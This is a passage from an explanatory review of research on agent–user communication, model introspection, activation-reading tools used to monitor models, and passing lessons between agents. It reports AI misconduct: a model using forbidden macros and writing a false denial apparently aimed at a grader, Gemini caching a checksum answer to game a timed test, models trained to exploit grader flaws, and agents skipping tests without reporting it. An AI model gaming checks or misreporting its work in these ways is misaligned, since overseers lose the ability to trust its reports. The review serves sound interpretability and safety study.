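Describing pictures is only a small part of working with an agent. Bansal and colleagues list twelve obstacles to common ground between users and agents, based on earlier research and their own experience of building agents. Five concern what the agent needs to tell the user, three concern what the user needs to tell the agent, and four affect communication in general. The list does not measure how often each obstacle occurs, but the experiments illustrate several of the general ones.

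Users need to be able to verify that an agent has understood them. In Zeng's experiment, GPT-5.2 matchers typically repeated the director's whole description, and sometimes then placed the wrong basket. Human matchers usually wrote just "got it" or "done". The choice of basket is evidence of understanding, but neither kind of reply proves it.

Consistency is another problem. Bansal and colleagues point out that an agent may behave differently each time because the model's output is partly random, or because its own actions have changed its surroundings. As a director, GPT-5.2 sometimes added new details to descriptions that had already worked. Some human matchers asked it for clarification and then gave up. In a survey afterwards, people rated AI partners below 3 out of 5 on average for qualities such as helpfulness and adaptability, and human partners between 4.25 and 4.88.

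Agents also have to avoid overburdening users. A 56-word description takes very little compute for another copy of GPT-5 to process, but a programmer who had to read one every time the payment test came up would soon stop reading them.

The games are better evidence about agreeing on names than about explaining work, because they barely involve the obstacles that concern what an agent has done. Misplacing a basket has no side effects, whereas a coding agent can disable a test and leave that out of its report.

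Tests with models alone can still help to find weaknesses cheaply. In *Social Veil*, Xuan, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran 720 scenarios in which two models pursued social goals. In three-quarters of them, one model spoke vaguely, followed a different cultural style, or let emotion crowd out information. These barriers reduced mutual understanding, as graded by GPT-4o, by more than 45% on average, and telling the other model to ask clarifying questions helped little. Human raters largely agreed with the scores. However, because both speakers were models, the study cannot show whether a person who received a vague answer would ask again or give up, as some of Zeng's participants did.

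### A tutor that keeps track of its user

An agent might avoid some of these failures by keeping track of what its user knows. Been Kim, who also worked on the AlphaZero study, and four colleagues at Google DeepMind propose this in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*. In agentic interpretability, a language model offers explanations without waiting for the right question, develops them over several exchanges, and adapts them to its picture of the user's knowledge. The aim is for the user to build an equally useful picture of the model.

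One of their hypothetical examples is a version of AlphaZero that can talk. It might detect that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with slow positional plans. It could then introduce a new word for one of its concepts, set puzzles just beyond the player's current ability, and answer questions. The four grandmasters had no such help. Schut and colleagues suggest letting players try their own moves against AlphaZero to see why it rejects them.

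Kim and colleagues say the method depends on a cooperative model. A deceptive one could mislead the user, and even an honest conversation may miss important behaviour. For high-stakes safety work, they think methods that examine a model's internals are a better fit. They also warn that a model's picture of its user may change its behaviour in subtle and unwanted ways. As a partial safeguard, researchers could alter a model's activations during the conversation and check whether its explanations match the effects. They compare this to surgeons talking to a patient during brain surgery to learn what each area does.

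Conversational explanations are difficult to evaluate because the user's replies help shape them. Two people who start with the same question may receive different explanations, so researchers cannot easily repeat a conversation with one thing changed. Users may also be unable to judge whether an explanation of a superhuman concept is correct. Kim and colleagues suggest using language models as stand-ins for users where appropriate, and measuring practical results, such as whether people debug a model faster. In the earlier study of planning explanations, researchers similarly measured a practical result by timing people playing Sokoban.

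Jones and colleagues found that copies of GPT-5 understood GPT-5 far better than people did, which is a reason to be careful about using models as stand-ins for people. A more convincing test would give people puzzles before and after the lessons, as in the AlphaZero study, and compare them with a group that received the same lessons in a fixed form. This could measure the benefit of adapting to the user even if every conversation were different.

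### Terms private to one user and one agent

A pact between a person and an agent may disappear when the session ends. To preserve it, *Private Etymology* (Ueno, 2026) proposes that the AI system keep a record of how an expression acquired its meaning between one user and one AI, including who proposed it, whether the other accepted it, and how its use later changed. "Private" means specific to the two partners, not secret.

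In Ueno's invented example, an AI adds a raccoon emoji to a remark about an absurd mishap that nobody could have prevented. After the AI and the user have both used the emoji several times, it can convey on its own that the event was unavoidable, that the speaker is mildly resigned, that nobody is to blame, and that they have been through this before. A dictionary entry could list these meanings, but it would not show that the user had agreed to them.

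Ueno has built a prototype that displays accepted symbols on an Apple Watch. A language model classifies the evidence in a conversation, and ordinary code then decides whether to update a symbol, so the AI cannot establish a meaning just by proposing it. The prototype covers only this decision, and Ueno says the design requirements have not yet been empirically validated. It is not yet known whether people would want such a record or whether it would prevent misunderstandings.

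Private terms can also shut other people out. If a coding agent and a programmer started calling every harmless oddity in the shop "a raccoon", a colleague who read "two raccoons today" in a handover would learn nothing from it. The record of the term's origin might help. Researchers could test this by showing the record to a newcomer, presenting some new oddities, and checking whether the newcomer applies the term to the same ones as the original pair.

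## Tests of whether models can describe what happens inside them

When an agent tells a programmer "the test was flaky, so I skipped it", the two can agree on what every word means and the stated reason can still be false. In the picture games and chess lessons, both sides could see what they were discussing, but a programmer can't see an agent's reasons. The agent's account of them is useful only if the underlying model has some access to the causes of its own behaviour. Researchers can test for this access because they can read and change a model's activations.

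An account can meet three standards. It is plausible if it sounds reasonable to somebody who knows the situation. It is predictive if it lets a listener foresee what the model will do in new cases. It is causal if it names something without which the model would have acted differently. Suppose the agent in the shop actually switches off any test whose error message mentions a timeout, and nearly all the flaky tests there produce such messages. "Because it was flaky" would then be plausible and would predict almost every case, but it would name the wrong cause. The programmer might discover this only when the agent switched off a test that timed out every time because the payment system was down.

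### Adding a known concept to a model's activations

Researchers can check a model's report of its internal state only if they know what that state is. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026, first released in October 2025), Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, created the state deliberately. Lindsey gave Claude models requests such as "Tell me about dust", recorded the activations just before the reply, and subtracted the average activations for other words. The result was a list of numbers, v, that represents dust.

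In a new conversation, Lindsey told the model that researchers can inject "thoughts" into its network, and asked whether it detected one and what it was about. While the model processed the question and wrote its answer, software changed the activations h in one layer to

h′ = h + αv

where α sets the strength of the injection. An answer counted as a success only if it was coherent, reported an injected thought, named the right concept, and made the report before mentioning the concept. The order matters because a model can also read its own text. In one failed trial, Claude denied detecting anything, wrote the word "amphitheaters" where it made no sense, and only then reported an injected thought about amphitheatres.

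Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 performed best. Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the most favourable layer and strength. It reported no injected thoughts in 100 trials without an injection, so its false alarm rate is probably below 3%. In most failures it reported nothing. Sometimes it denied detecting a thought in words that the injection had clearly influenced. For example, it added "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed" after an injection of "ocean". Strong injections made its answers incoherent.

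An injection might make a model more likely to answer "yes" to any question. Lindsey therefore injected the same patterns while asking unrelated questions whose correct answer was "no", and the number of "yes" answers did not rise. The injection might also make the model more inclined to talk about dust, and claiming to detect a thought may be the easiest way to bring it up. To test this, Lindsey invited the model to discuss any concept it liked if it detected nothing. The success rate was 18%, almost the same as before.

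Lindsey sets four conditions for calling a model's report of its internal state introspective. The report must be accurate. It must depend on the internal state, so that a different state would have led to a different report. This dependence must not run through text the model has already written. The model must also represent the state as its own, and not just become more likely to produce a particular word. Lindsey has only indirect evidence for the last condition. *Introspection or entropy?*, a critique that includes a replication with open models, accepts that the experiments show accuracy and dependence on the internal state, though only in limited cases.

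Another of Lindsey's experiments comes closer to testing whether a model can explain a past action. Lindsey inserted the word "bread" into Claude's side of a conversation, where it made no sense. In its next reply, Claude called the word an accident. But when Lindsey also injected the pattern for bread into the activations from before that word, Claude accepted the word as intentional. Its answer therefore depended on its earlier internal state as well as on the text. An agent asked whether it meant to switch off a test might likewise draw on its earlier internal state instead of guessing. However, Claude's claim that it intended the word was false, since Lindsey had written it.

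### Detecting a change without identifying it

Lindsey's success rate combines two abilities, detecting an injection and naming its content. Lederman and Mahowald measured them separately in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (March 2026), using 821 concepts in two large open models. The rates, which exclude incoherent answers, varied widely by layer.

| Model | Reported an injected thought | Named the right concept | False alarms |
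|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 3.6% to 53.9% | 1.3% to 13.9% | 0 of 30 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 4.3% to 31.7% | 0.7% to 12.9% | 0 of 50 |

"Apple" was the most common wrong guess for both models, making up 74.8% of Qwen's wrong guesses and 21.3% of Llama's. The wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete and pleasant things, whatever the researchers had injected. If the models had partial access to the content, an injection of "bread" should at least have led to related guesses such as "toast".

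Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual but not what it is, and that they name the right concept only because the injection keeps pushing them to say the word. Two further results fit this conclusion. Correct names became much rarer when the researchers stopped the injection before the model began its answer. When they put the injected word into the conversation beforehand, correct names at one layer of Qwen rose from 6.1% to 23.8%, while detection improved by no more than 11.4 percentage points at any layer. Lederman and Mahowald compare this to the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson's account of human introspection, in which people sense that something has happened in their minds and then make up what it was.

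Even the detection rates overstate how well Qwen detects injections, because it also agreed with unrelated claims while under injection. With a strong injection at the layer where it detected most, Qwen said 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands, and agreed 16.3% of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. Both rates were lower than the rate for the real question at that layer, so agreeableness does not explain the whole effect. At many other layers, though, Qwen was as likely to say that a different model had received an injection as to say that it had received one itself.

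A model can also detect more than its answers show. In trials where the models answered "no", activations in the middle layers often favoured "yes" over "no" 10 to 1,000 times more strongly than without an injection, but later layers reversed this. The later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant seems to matter a great deal for detection. Macar, Yang and colleagues found in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* that detection is strongest when the model answers as an assistant, and Lindsey found no net ability to detect injections in models without this training.

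If the same holds for ordinary work, an agent that writes "something was odd about that step, probably the network" may be right that something was odd but have invented the cause. A programmer would then be better off examining the step and ignoring the diagnosis.

### Reports that change with a tool's description

A report about progress should stay the same if only the wording of the situation changes. *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (Szeider, March 2026) tested this with four agents that had to submit data to a system. The task was impossible because the system rejected every submission with a new demand, and no agent completed it in any of 200 runs. With each action, the agent had to rate its state from 1 (at ease) to 7 (maximum distress).

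Some agents had a tool that, according to its description, cleared their internal state and relieved "processing strain". The tool only returned a message that the reset was complete. After using it, the agents lowered their ratings by an average of 1.17 points, with average drops by model ranging from 0.38 for GPT-5.1 to 1.52 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. With a neutrally described tool that only reported that the system was running, ratings fell less in all four models, and not at all in Claude Opus 4.5.

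Part of the drop could have happened without the description. The agents chose when to use the tool, and if they chose moments of high distress, their next ratings would tend to be lower anyway. But when Szeider varied the wording, the soothing description with a neutral reply lowered ratings by 1.29 points, and for GPT-5.1 a neutral description with the soothing reply did not change them.

Szeider leaves open whether the reports were false or whether the description changed some internal state that the agents then reported correctly. An agent told that it has been reset might process the next step differently. The second explanation does not work for the runs in which Szeider told the agents to rate only whether their submissions were succeeding and to treat words such as "strain" as cosmetic. In two of the four models, the tool still lowered the ratings, although every submission had failed.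 In the shop, renaming a testing tool from "run tests" to "stabilise tests" could likewise make an agent report more progress than it had made.

### What models say about their habits

Reports about habits are easier to check, because researchers can watch what an agent does over many tasks. *AGENTHABIT* (Song, Yang and colleagues, September 2026) classified agents' behaviour in 23 respects, such as when they ask the user questions and what they do when a user's requirements conflict. The researchers ran 18 models three times on each of 86 everyday tasks, with one language model playing the user and another labelling the behaviour in each run.

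The researchers then asked 14 of the models a multiple-choice question about each habit ten times, with the options in a different order each time. The answer a model chose most often matched its most common behaviour in 50.9% of cases, compared with 33.3% for random choices. GPT-5.6 Terra did best, with 16 of 23 habits right, and Claude Haiku 4.5 did worst, with eight, about what guessing would produce. Some mismatches may be labelling errors, since the labels agreed with most human annotators only 84% of the time.

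Random choice is an easy baseline to beat because the models behaved fairly alike. A model with no knowledge of itself could score above 33.3% by describing a typical AI assistant. A stricter test would check whether each model's answers fit its own behaviour better than they fit other models' behaviour. Lederman and Mahowald cite a related result by Binder and colleagues (2025), who found that a model predicted its own behaviour more accurately than a second model trained on records of that behaviour. Self-descriptions can therefore contain information that an observer lacks. However, a user who chose an agent by its answers to Song's questions would be wrong about roughly half of its habits.

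### Training models to answer questions about activations

Models may report poorly on themselves because they lack practice. Fonseca Rivera (2025), in *Training Introspective Behavior*, trained a seven-billion-parameter model to report brief injections like Lindsey's, and its accuracy on cases left out of the training rose from 0.4% to 85%. The 20% that Lindsey measured is therefore not an upper limit. But these cases were new examples of the same question. The skill would have to generalize much further for a model to report the causes of an ordinary decision, which nobody injects and which may not form a single pattern.

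Researchers can also control the cause of a behaviour by training a model to show it. Lederman and Mahowald describe work by Betley and colleagues (2025) in which models trained to make risky decisions could say, when asked, that they tended to take risks. This account correctly describes a general tendency, but a user could not learn from it which feature of a particular case had led to a particular choice.

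Another approach is to train a separate model, called an activation oracle, to answer questions about the activations of the model being studied. Each training example needs a known answer, which can come from an instruction given to the studied model. For example, an assistant is told to work a paradox from quantum mechanics into its next reply. The oracle receives activations from later in the conversation, without the text, and has to describe how the assistant is engaging the user.

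*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) tested such oracles on kinds of questions absent from their training. Oracles first trained to turn activations into text in general did better than those that were not, so some of the skill carries over. But rewording a question could shift the scores by 10% in either direction. In one test, oracles with a lot of this earlier training ignored the question and tried to reproduce the original text instead.

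The oracles also confidently made things up. When the researchers asked about a conversation on bypassing electronic locks, one oracle gave a reason involving memorable brand names. A question makes this worse because it suggests an answer. For example, an oracle asked "Did the agent skip the test because it was flaky?" can say "yes" without using the activations.

### Descriptions that software can turn back into activations

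The main method in the paper by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, a natural language autoencoder, describes activations without using questions. It consists of two models that start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives one list of activations, h, and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The reconstructor receives only these paragraphs and produces a new list, ĥ. The difference between h and ĥ measures how much the description lost.

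The researchers first train both parts on summaries written by Claude, so that the descriptions begin as readable English. Then they reward the verbalizer for descriptions from which the reconstructor can rebuild the activations, and train the reconstructor to rebuild them more closely. They report the result as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

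Here h̄ is the average of all the activations, and ‖h − ĥ‖² is the sum of the squared differences between the entries of h and ĥ. An FVE of 0 means the descriptions work no better than always guessing the average, and an FVE of 1 means they allow the activations to be rebuilt perfectly. If guessing the average gave an error of 0.50 and the descriptions reduced it to 0.15, the FVE would be 0.70. The FVE was 0.3 to 0.4 after the first stage of training and 0.6 to 0.8 for the finished versions. The finished versions' descriptions therefore miss 20% to 40% of the variation. Because the formula treats all variation alike, the missing part could include the reason for a decision.

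A high score does not guarantee a true description either. Like the sender and receiver in a referential game, the verbalizer and reconstructor could develop a private code that earns reward but only looks like English. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked for this by paraphrasing the descriptions, reordering their points and translating them into French. The reconstructor did only slightly worse, so most of the information is in the words' ordinary meanings.

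Many individual claims were still false. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the passage did not mention. Broad themes were right more often than names and quotations, and a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring words. The share of false claims stayed about the same throughout training. These checks cover only claims about the text the model was reading, because no one has an independent record of what the model "thinks" for checking the other claims.

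### From a description to a cause

Researchers can test whether a description of a model's activations names a cause of the model's behavior by editing the description. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 was asked to complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". The description of its activations at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit, before Claude had written any of the second line. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description and made matching changes elsewhere in it. They then rebuilt activations from the original and edited descriptions and added the difference to Claude's own activations. With this change, Claude most often ended the couplet with "mouse" or "house", though the method worked only about half the time.

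The edit may just have made Claude more likely to write "mouse". A second experiment avoids this problem. A user asked for an odd number, but Claude's instructions said that even numbers would earn a reward, and Claude almost always gave an even number without mentioning the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and altered Claude's activations to match. Claude then gave odd numbers much more often, although the edit did not mention odd numbers. The result depended on small details of the setup, but it is good evidence that this description included a cause of Claude's choice that Claude did not mention.

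The method has also helped explain mistakes in tool use. The researchers gave Claude an arithmetic problem with the answer 491 and a calculation tool rigged to return 492. Claude reported 491 and did not mention the conflict. The descriptions suggested Claude had worked out 491 before using the tool. A separate technique, which traces how much each internal feature contributes to the output, confirmed that this earlier answer had outweighed the tool's. A programmer who saw only the final message would have thought the number came from the tool.

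Some cases lack such support. During training, Claude Mythos Preview had to write a program without macros. It used one anyway and added a line to the program stating that it had not. The descriptions presented this line as a way to mislead whoever graded the work, but Claude wrote nothing that mentioned a grader. The false line is in the program itself, but the motive is inferred from the descriptions, which often contain errors.

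In the most practical test, an audit, an AI agent had to find out why a model behaved strangely. Other researchers had secretly trained the model to exploit known flaws in an automatic grader, for example by adding chocolate to recipes because the grader supposedly scored them higher. With the autoencoder, the agent could succeed without seeing any of the model's training data, which earlier tools had not reliably made possible. The autoencoder helped the agent connect the odd habits to their common origin, but did not help it find many more of them.

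Each description takes about 500 tokens and covers the activations at a single token, which limits how much of an agent's work anyone can examine this way. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to describe every token in a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. An engineer reviewing a day's work in the shop would have to choose a few moments to examine, such as the edit to the test file.

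### Which internal states can reach speech

An honest agent can report a cause only if that cause can influence its words. In the Anthropic paper *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) look for internal states that can influence what a model says. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, estimates which words a set of activations makes the model more likely to say, now or later.

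A Jacobian is a table that shows how much each number in a result changes when each number in the input changes slightly. Here the input is the activations h in one layer, and the result is the activations in the last layer, at the same position in the text or a later one. Gurnee and colleagues calculate this table at many positions in 1,000 texts and take the average, J. The model already has a fixed table, W, that turns the last layer's activations into a score for every token in its vocabulary. The lens applies it to J·h after rescaling:

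scores = W · norm(J · h)

The words with the highest scores form a short list. Averaging across texts separates a general readiness to produce a word from an effect in one text. Suppose a small change in the activations raises the score for "bug" by 6 in one text, leaves it unchanged in a second, and lowers it by 3 in a third. The average effect is 1. A change that raises the score by 4 in all three texts has an average effect of 4, so the lens gives it more weight.

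When Claude Sonnet 4.5 read code with a bug in it, the lens showed that Claude had registered the bug before writing anything about it. When Claude had to count to five, the lens showed the words "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the request nor the answer.

Gurnee and colleagues claim that these word-like states form a small, privileged part of the model's activity, which they call the J-space. The model can report these states, hold them when instructed to, and use them for several kinds of reasoning. It cannot report most of its other activity. When the researchers suppressed the J-space, the model still wrote fluently and, according to Anthropic's summary, recalled simple facts, but it struggled with more complex reasoning. The researchers compare the J-space to the "global workspace" that some neuroscientists use to explain which information people can consciously access,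 but they take no position on whether the model has experiences.

One experiment tested whether the internal states that shape what a model says also affect what it does. The researchers trained a model only on what it would say if somebody interrupted it and asked it to reflect on its ethical principles. Its behaviour then improved in similar situations even when nobody interrupted it. When they removed the newly learnt states from the J-space, most of the improvement disappeared. For these principles at least, the states the model would have talked about also affected what it did.

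If the claim is right, it limits what an agent can honestly explain. When the cause of an action lies outside the J-space, the agent can only infer it from the text of the session, as an outsider would. It also means that a concept in the list is only a possible cause. While the agent edits the test file, "flaky" might rank highly because the agent is about to use the word in its report. To test whether the concept caused the edit, an engineer would have to suppress that state and see whether the agent still made the edit.

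The lens produces mostly noise in the first third of the layers, and each entry in its list is a single token, so it can miss a concept that takes several words. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, found in October that some positions in the texts contribute very noisy values to the average. Their improved version groups similar activations, calculates a separate table for each group and largely discards the groups that give poor results. This version recovers the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably. Improvements like this would not give the lens a word for a distinction that people have never named, because it can choose only from the model's existing vocabulary.

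### Use as a safeguard

Anthropic already uses tools that translate activations into text to monitor deployed models. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 3 December 2026) reports that this translation is proving tractable, while a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult. The team does not yet consider the tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The need for them is growing because newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Lindsey's example is Claude Mythos 5.2, which solves problems without written reasoning much better than earlier Claude models.

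Most companies that use agents could not apply these methods even if they were reliable, because they rent a closed model and see only its text. The shop's programmer can still test a stated reason from outside. Besides giving the agent a test that fails every time, the programmer can restore the session to just before the edit and run copies that differ only in whether the error message mentions a timeout. If the agent leaves the payment test alone much more often when the mention is removed, then the mention influenced the edit, even if the agent gives a different reason.

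## Experiments in passing experience from one agent to another

Researchers can test an account of past work by giving it to an agent with a similar task and seeing whether that agent does better. They then damage the account and see whether the benefit disappears. This doesn't require access to activations. The receiver is often a later session of the same model. The model's weights stay fixed between tasks, so the later session's only information about the earlier work is what the scaffold puts into its prompt. It therefore depends on the account as much as another company's agent would.

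### From a finished task to text in a prompt

Suppose the coding agent has finished the tax work in the shop, and the scaffold has kept the log. If the scaffold later shows another agent the steps exactly as they happened, those steps are raw experience. A language model can also read the log and write condensed experience, such as the lesson "Before editing a failing test, run it several times and check whether two requests overlap." Condensed experience need not be advice. *When Does Memory Help Multi-Trajectory Inference for Tool-Use LLM Agents?* (2026) also tests extracting single facts, such as where a configuration file is.

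The scaffold stores these texts, usually with one embedding for each text as a whole. When a new task arrives, software computes an embedding a of its description and compares it with each stored embedding b:

cos(a, b) = a · b / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

This cosine similarity is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. The scaffold inserts the few most similar entries into the agent's prompt, under a heading that presents them as earlier experience.

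Written lessons of this kind began with two systems. In Reflexion (2023), an agent writes a reflection on the feedback from one attempt and reads it before the next. ExpeL (2024) carries lessons over to new tasks by extracting general insights from successes and failures on training tasks. It then gives the agent these insights along with records of successful attempts at similar tasks.

### Damaging what the agent receives

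In *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents rely on the experience they receive. They used 13 language models, nine sets of tasks and four memory systems: ExpeL; Dynamic Cheatsheet, which keeps updating a collection of useful solutions; ReasoningBank, which stores only lessons; and G-Memory, which serves teams of agents. The researchers kept the headings in the experience and damaged the content beneath them.

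| Damage | Raw experience | Condensed experience |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | No steps under the heading | No lesson under the heading |
| Shuffle | The steps in random order | Not used |
| Irrelevant | The record of an unrelated task | A remark such as "Art expresses human creativity and emotion" |
| Corrupt | Not used | Error markers in place of some words |
| Filler | Not used | Rows of symbols |

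Damaging the raw experience usually lowered performance. In ALFWorld, a simulated household where agents do chores through text commands, a G-Memory team running on Qwen3-235B completed 105 of 134 tasks with its examples and lessons intact. It completed 64 when unrelated records replaced the curated examples, but 104 when symbols replaced the lessons. The score of a team running on GPT-5.2 fell from 75.4% to 47.0% when the researchers shuffled the steps in the records of its own earlier work.

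Among six Qwen3 models, the larger ones completed more tasks but did not make better use of lessons. Damaging the lessons affected the larger models about as little as it affected the smaller ones, even though each model had written its own lessons.

The lessons might have mattered more if the agents had had no raw experience to draw on. ReasoningBank, which stores none, allows a test of this. On WebArena, a set of tasks on simulated websites, removing its lessons lowered the success rate in all four groups of tasks. But agents did about as well, and sometimes slightly better, when the lessons were replaced with symbols or irrelevant remarks. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the agents benefited from superficial features, such as having a block of text where the lessons would be.

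The symbols and irrelevant remarks are better evidence than the corrupted lessons because they leave an agent no advice to follow. In the paper's example of corrupted lessons, most of the advice is still readable, so an agent could follow it and do as well as with the intact lessons.

### Three proposed causes

Zhao and colleagues first blame the lessons. One ExpeL lesson is to look up the exact name when search results are ambiguous, which a capable model would probably do anyway.

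They also suspect that models give lessons too little weight. They divided the prompt into instructions, lessons, records and the current task so far, and estimated how sensitive the model's output was to each part. For a part with n tokens, the score is

score = (1/n) · Σ ‖∂L/∂eᵢ‖

Here eᵢ is the embedding of token i, and L is an error measure that falls as the model's output becomes more probable. Lessons scored low, records moderately, and the current task highest. But the researchers calculated these scores only at the point just before the agent's final action, when a lesson about where to look first would already have had its effect.

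The third cause is that experience can add little on some tasks. On two sets of 100 factual questions, Qwen3-32B with ExpeL answered 62 and 48 correctly. It answered 65 and 43 correctly with the records emptied, and 64 and 45 with the lessons replaced by symbols. These differences are so small that they could be due to chance.

Lessons can also do harm. Zhao and colleagues examined WebArena tasks that an agent completed without lessons but failed with them. They sorted the failures into three kinds: drifting from the user's goal towards one the lesson implied, trusting the lesson's description of a website over the page itself, and drawing a conclusion without checking it. Drifting accounted for 61% to 87% of these failures in two Qwen3 models, and for 19% to 45% in Gemini 2.5 Flash.

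In one case, a user asked for the names and prices of Anker chargers. The agent with lessons typed the search term but did not press Enter. It saw unrelated products, remembered a lesson about searches that find nothing, and told the user there were no such chargers. Without lessons, the same agent pressed Enter and found the chargers.

The paper's other two examples are less convincing. In one, the user asks about an order cancelled in 2022, but the answer marked correct describes an order dated May 2023 in the other example. In the other, the user asks for the latest "processing" order, but the answer marked correct names one whose status is "Pending". ReasoningBank uses a language model to judge success, and these verdicts suggest that the model can interpret words loosely.

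The failures also complicate the main finding, because an agent that cites a lesson while making a mistake is using the lesson's content. If lessons help with some tasks and hurt with others, replacing them with meaningless symbols would remove both effects and leave the success rate much the same. Zhao and colleagues therefore have good evidence that the content of these lessons brought little net benefit, but weaker evidence that agents ignored it.

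### Lessons that helped in long research tasks

*Beyond Final Scores* (Li, Yang and colleagues, August 2026) found a clearer benefit. The study gave seven models engineering and research tasks, such as speeding up a sorting program, with two to twelve hours allowed for each. Automatic checks scored the results from 0 to 1. Each model wrote a file of lessons from its best run on one task in each of four categories. It then attempted 19 other tasks three times each, using the file from the matching category.

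Li and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2 with these files and with access to the complete workspace of the earlier task. Across the models, the lessons raised the average score by 0.035 and the best-of-three score by 0.042, while the workspaces lowered them by 0.007 and 0.009. Results varied widely by model, with lessons raising GPT-5.5's average score by 0.063 and Opus 4.7's by only 0.001.

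DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote one detailed lesson file after a task in which it chose training examples to make a small model better at following instructions. On 50 test questions, an early attempt scored 0.52, against 0.48 for the untrained model, and the agent spent about two hours of training trying to repeat this gain. The standard error on 50 questions is 0.07, so the gain may have been noise. The file includes this mistake, an explanation of it, and a warning sign to watch for, which is scores that swing by 0.06 between similar strategies. It is inconsistent about the number of wasted rounds, giving about eight in one place and six in another. With this file, DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 0.26 higher on average in a task about serving a language model online.

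DeepSeek-V4-Pro had the largest average gain overall, 0.093. It scored zero in 13 of 57 runs without lessons and in none with them. Li and colleagues attribute much of this to its advice on checking constraints and undoing failed changes.

Other lessons misled the agents that wrote them. Opus 4.7 had learnt to store results for reuse, and spent six rounds applying this to inputs that rarely repeated. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote down a trick it called "semantic mocking". In a task about computing a checksum faster, it stored the answer during the warm-up and returned it during the timed test. This raised its best score on that task by 0.620 without making the computation faster. Without this result, Gemini's average change in best score over the 19 tasks would have been about −0.03 instead of +0.003.

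### Why the two studies differ

Agents did better with lessons than without them in ReasoningBank and in most of the models Li and colleagues tested. Only Zhao and colleagues checked whether the lessons' content was responsible. Li and colleagues did not try a file of irrelevant lessons, so any text that urges an agent to be careful might have produced some of the gain.

The studies also differed in how they gave agents the full earlier experience. Zhao's agents had step-by-step records in their prompts. Li's agents had only the location of the old workspace and a list of its files, and had to decide whether to open any. The poor results of Li's agents are therefore weak evidence about how useful records are to an agent that reads them.

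Detailed experience of the same task also helped in another of Li's experiments, which comes closer to Zhao's. Midway through a task, the researchers erased everything an agent had learnt and kept only its current solution. For six of the seven models, the next version was worse by an average of 0.036 to 0.145 than when the agent kept its experience. One agent went back to a sorting method it had already found to be slow.

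How similar the old and new tasks are probably explains much of the rest. An agent that has to heat an egg in ALFWorld can copy the steps from a record of heating a potato. None of the steps for choosing training data can be copied into a task about serving a model, but a warning about small samples applies to both. A general warning also has more chances to help in a task that lasts several hours than in one limited to 20 or 30 actions. In a related result, *Learning to Coach for Experiential Learning* (2026) found that experience carried over well between problems in an interactive game but hardly at all between self-contained mathematics problems.

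The lessons also differed in quality. A ReasoningBank entry has a title, a one-sentence description and up to five sentences of insight, whereas DeepSeek's file fills more than a page with numbers, causes and conditions. Better writing might not overcome the limits of putting lessons in a prompt. *Procedural Memory Distillation* (2026) found that only placing insights in the prompt gave inconsistent gains across four sciences, and that training the model on its experience worked better.

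Researchers could tell these explanations apart by repeating Li's tasks with the original lessons, with irrelevant lessons of the same length, and with the old log in the prompt. If the irrelevant lessons helped as much as the originals, Zhao's conclusion would extend to long tasks.

Two projects change how agents receive experience. *Rethinking Experience Utilization in Self-Evolving Language Model Agents* (2026), by Zhao's group, lets an agent call up experience mid-task when it needs it. *Causal Intervention-Based Memory Selection for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) estimates whether each memory improves the answer and keeps only those that do, instead of selecting by similarity. In tests on long conversations, this approach gave the best answers of the methods compared and stopped the model from adopting memories the researchers had poisoned.

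### Merging lessons from different agents

When many agents contribute lessons to a shared collection, it fills with near-duplicates. *XferAgent* (Li, Bai and colleagues, October 2026) describes a system that merges them. Each agent keeps a detailed local collection and adds a shorter version of each lesson to the shared one, leaving out the original task, the answer and the full record. Every lesson is labeled "success" or "failure".

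For each new contribution, the system looks for shared lessons with the same label and a cosine similarity above a minimum. If it finds none, it adds the contribution as a new lesson. If it finds exactly one, it merges the two. If it finds several, it merges the contribution with the most similar lesson only when that lesson's similarity is higher than the next highest by a set margin (0.03 by default). With similarities of 0.91 and 0.86 it would merge, but with 0.91 and 0.90 it would add a new lesson.

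The rule guards against matching a lesson to the wrong candidate, but it can still merge two lessons that should stay separate. "Rerun a flaky test before skipping it" and "Rerun a flaky test after changing it" might have very similar embeddings, and the system would merge them if no other shared lesson were close. The rule also cannot detect whether two agents mean the same thing by "flaky", since it compares the wording of lessons and not the tests that each agent would call flaky.

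XferAgent also considers how well each lesson has worked. If an agent has used a lesson n times with a total outcome score of z, and s is the lesson's estimated score among other agents, the combined score is

(z + κs) / (n + κ)

The constant κ determines how long the others' experience dominates. If κ is 5 and s is 0.8, an agent would rate the lesson at 0.5 after one success in five uses, and at 0.26 after nine successes in 45 uses.

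On 301 GAIA questions, which require several steps and the use of tools, GPT-5.6 Luna scored 52.2% with XferAgent and 48.2% with no memory. The five rival memory systems all scored lower than the model did with no memory. XferAgent also came first on ALFWorld, by one task out of 274 (88.7% against 88.3% for the next best), and on a programming test, by two tasks out of 60 (53.3% against 50.0%).

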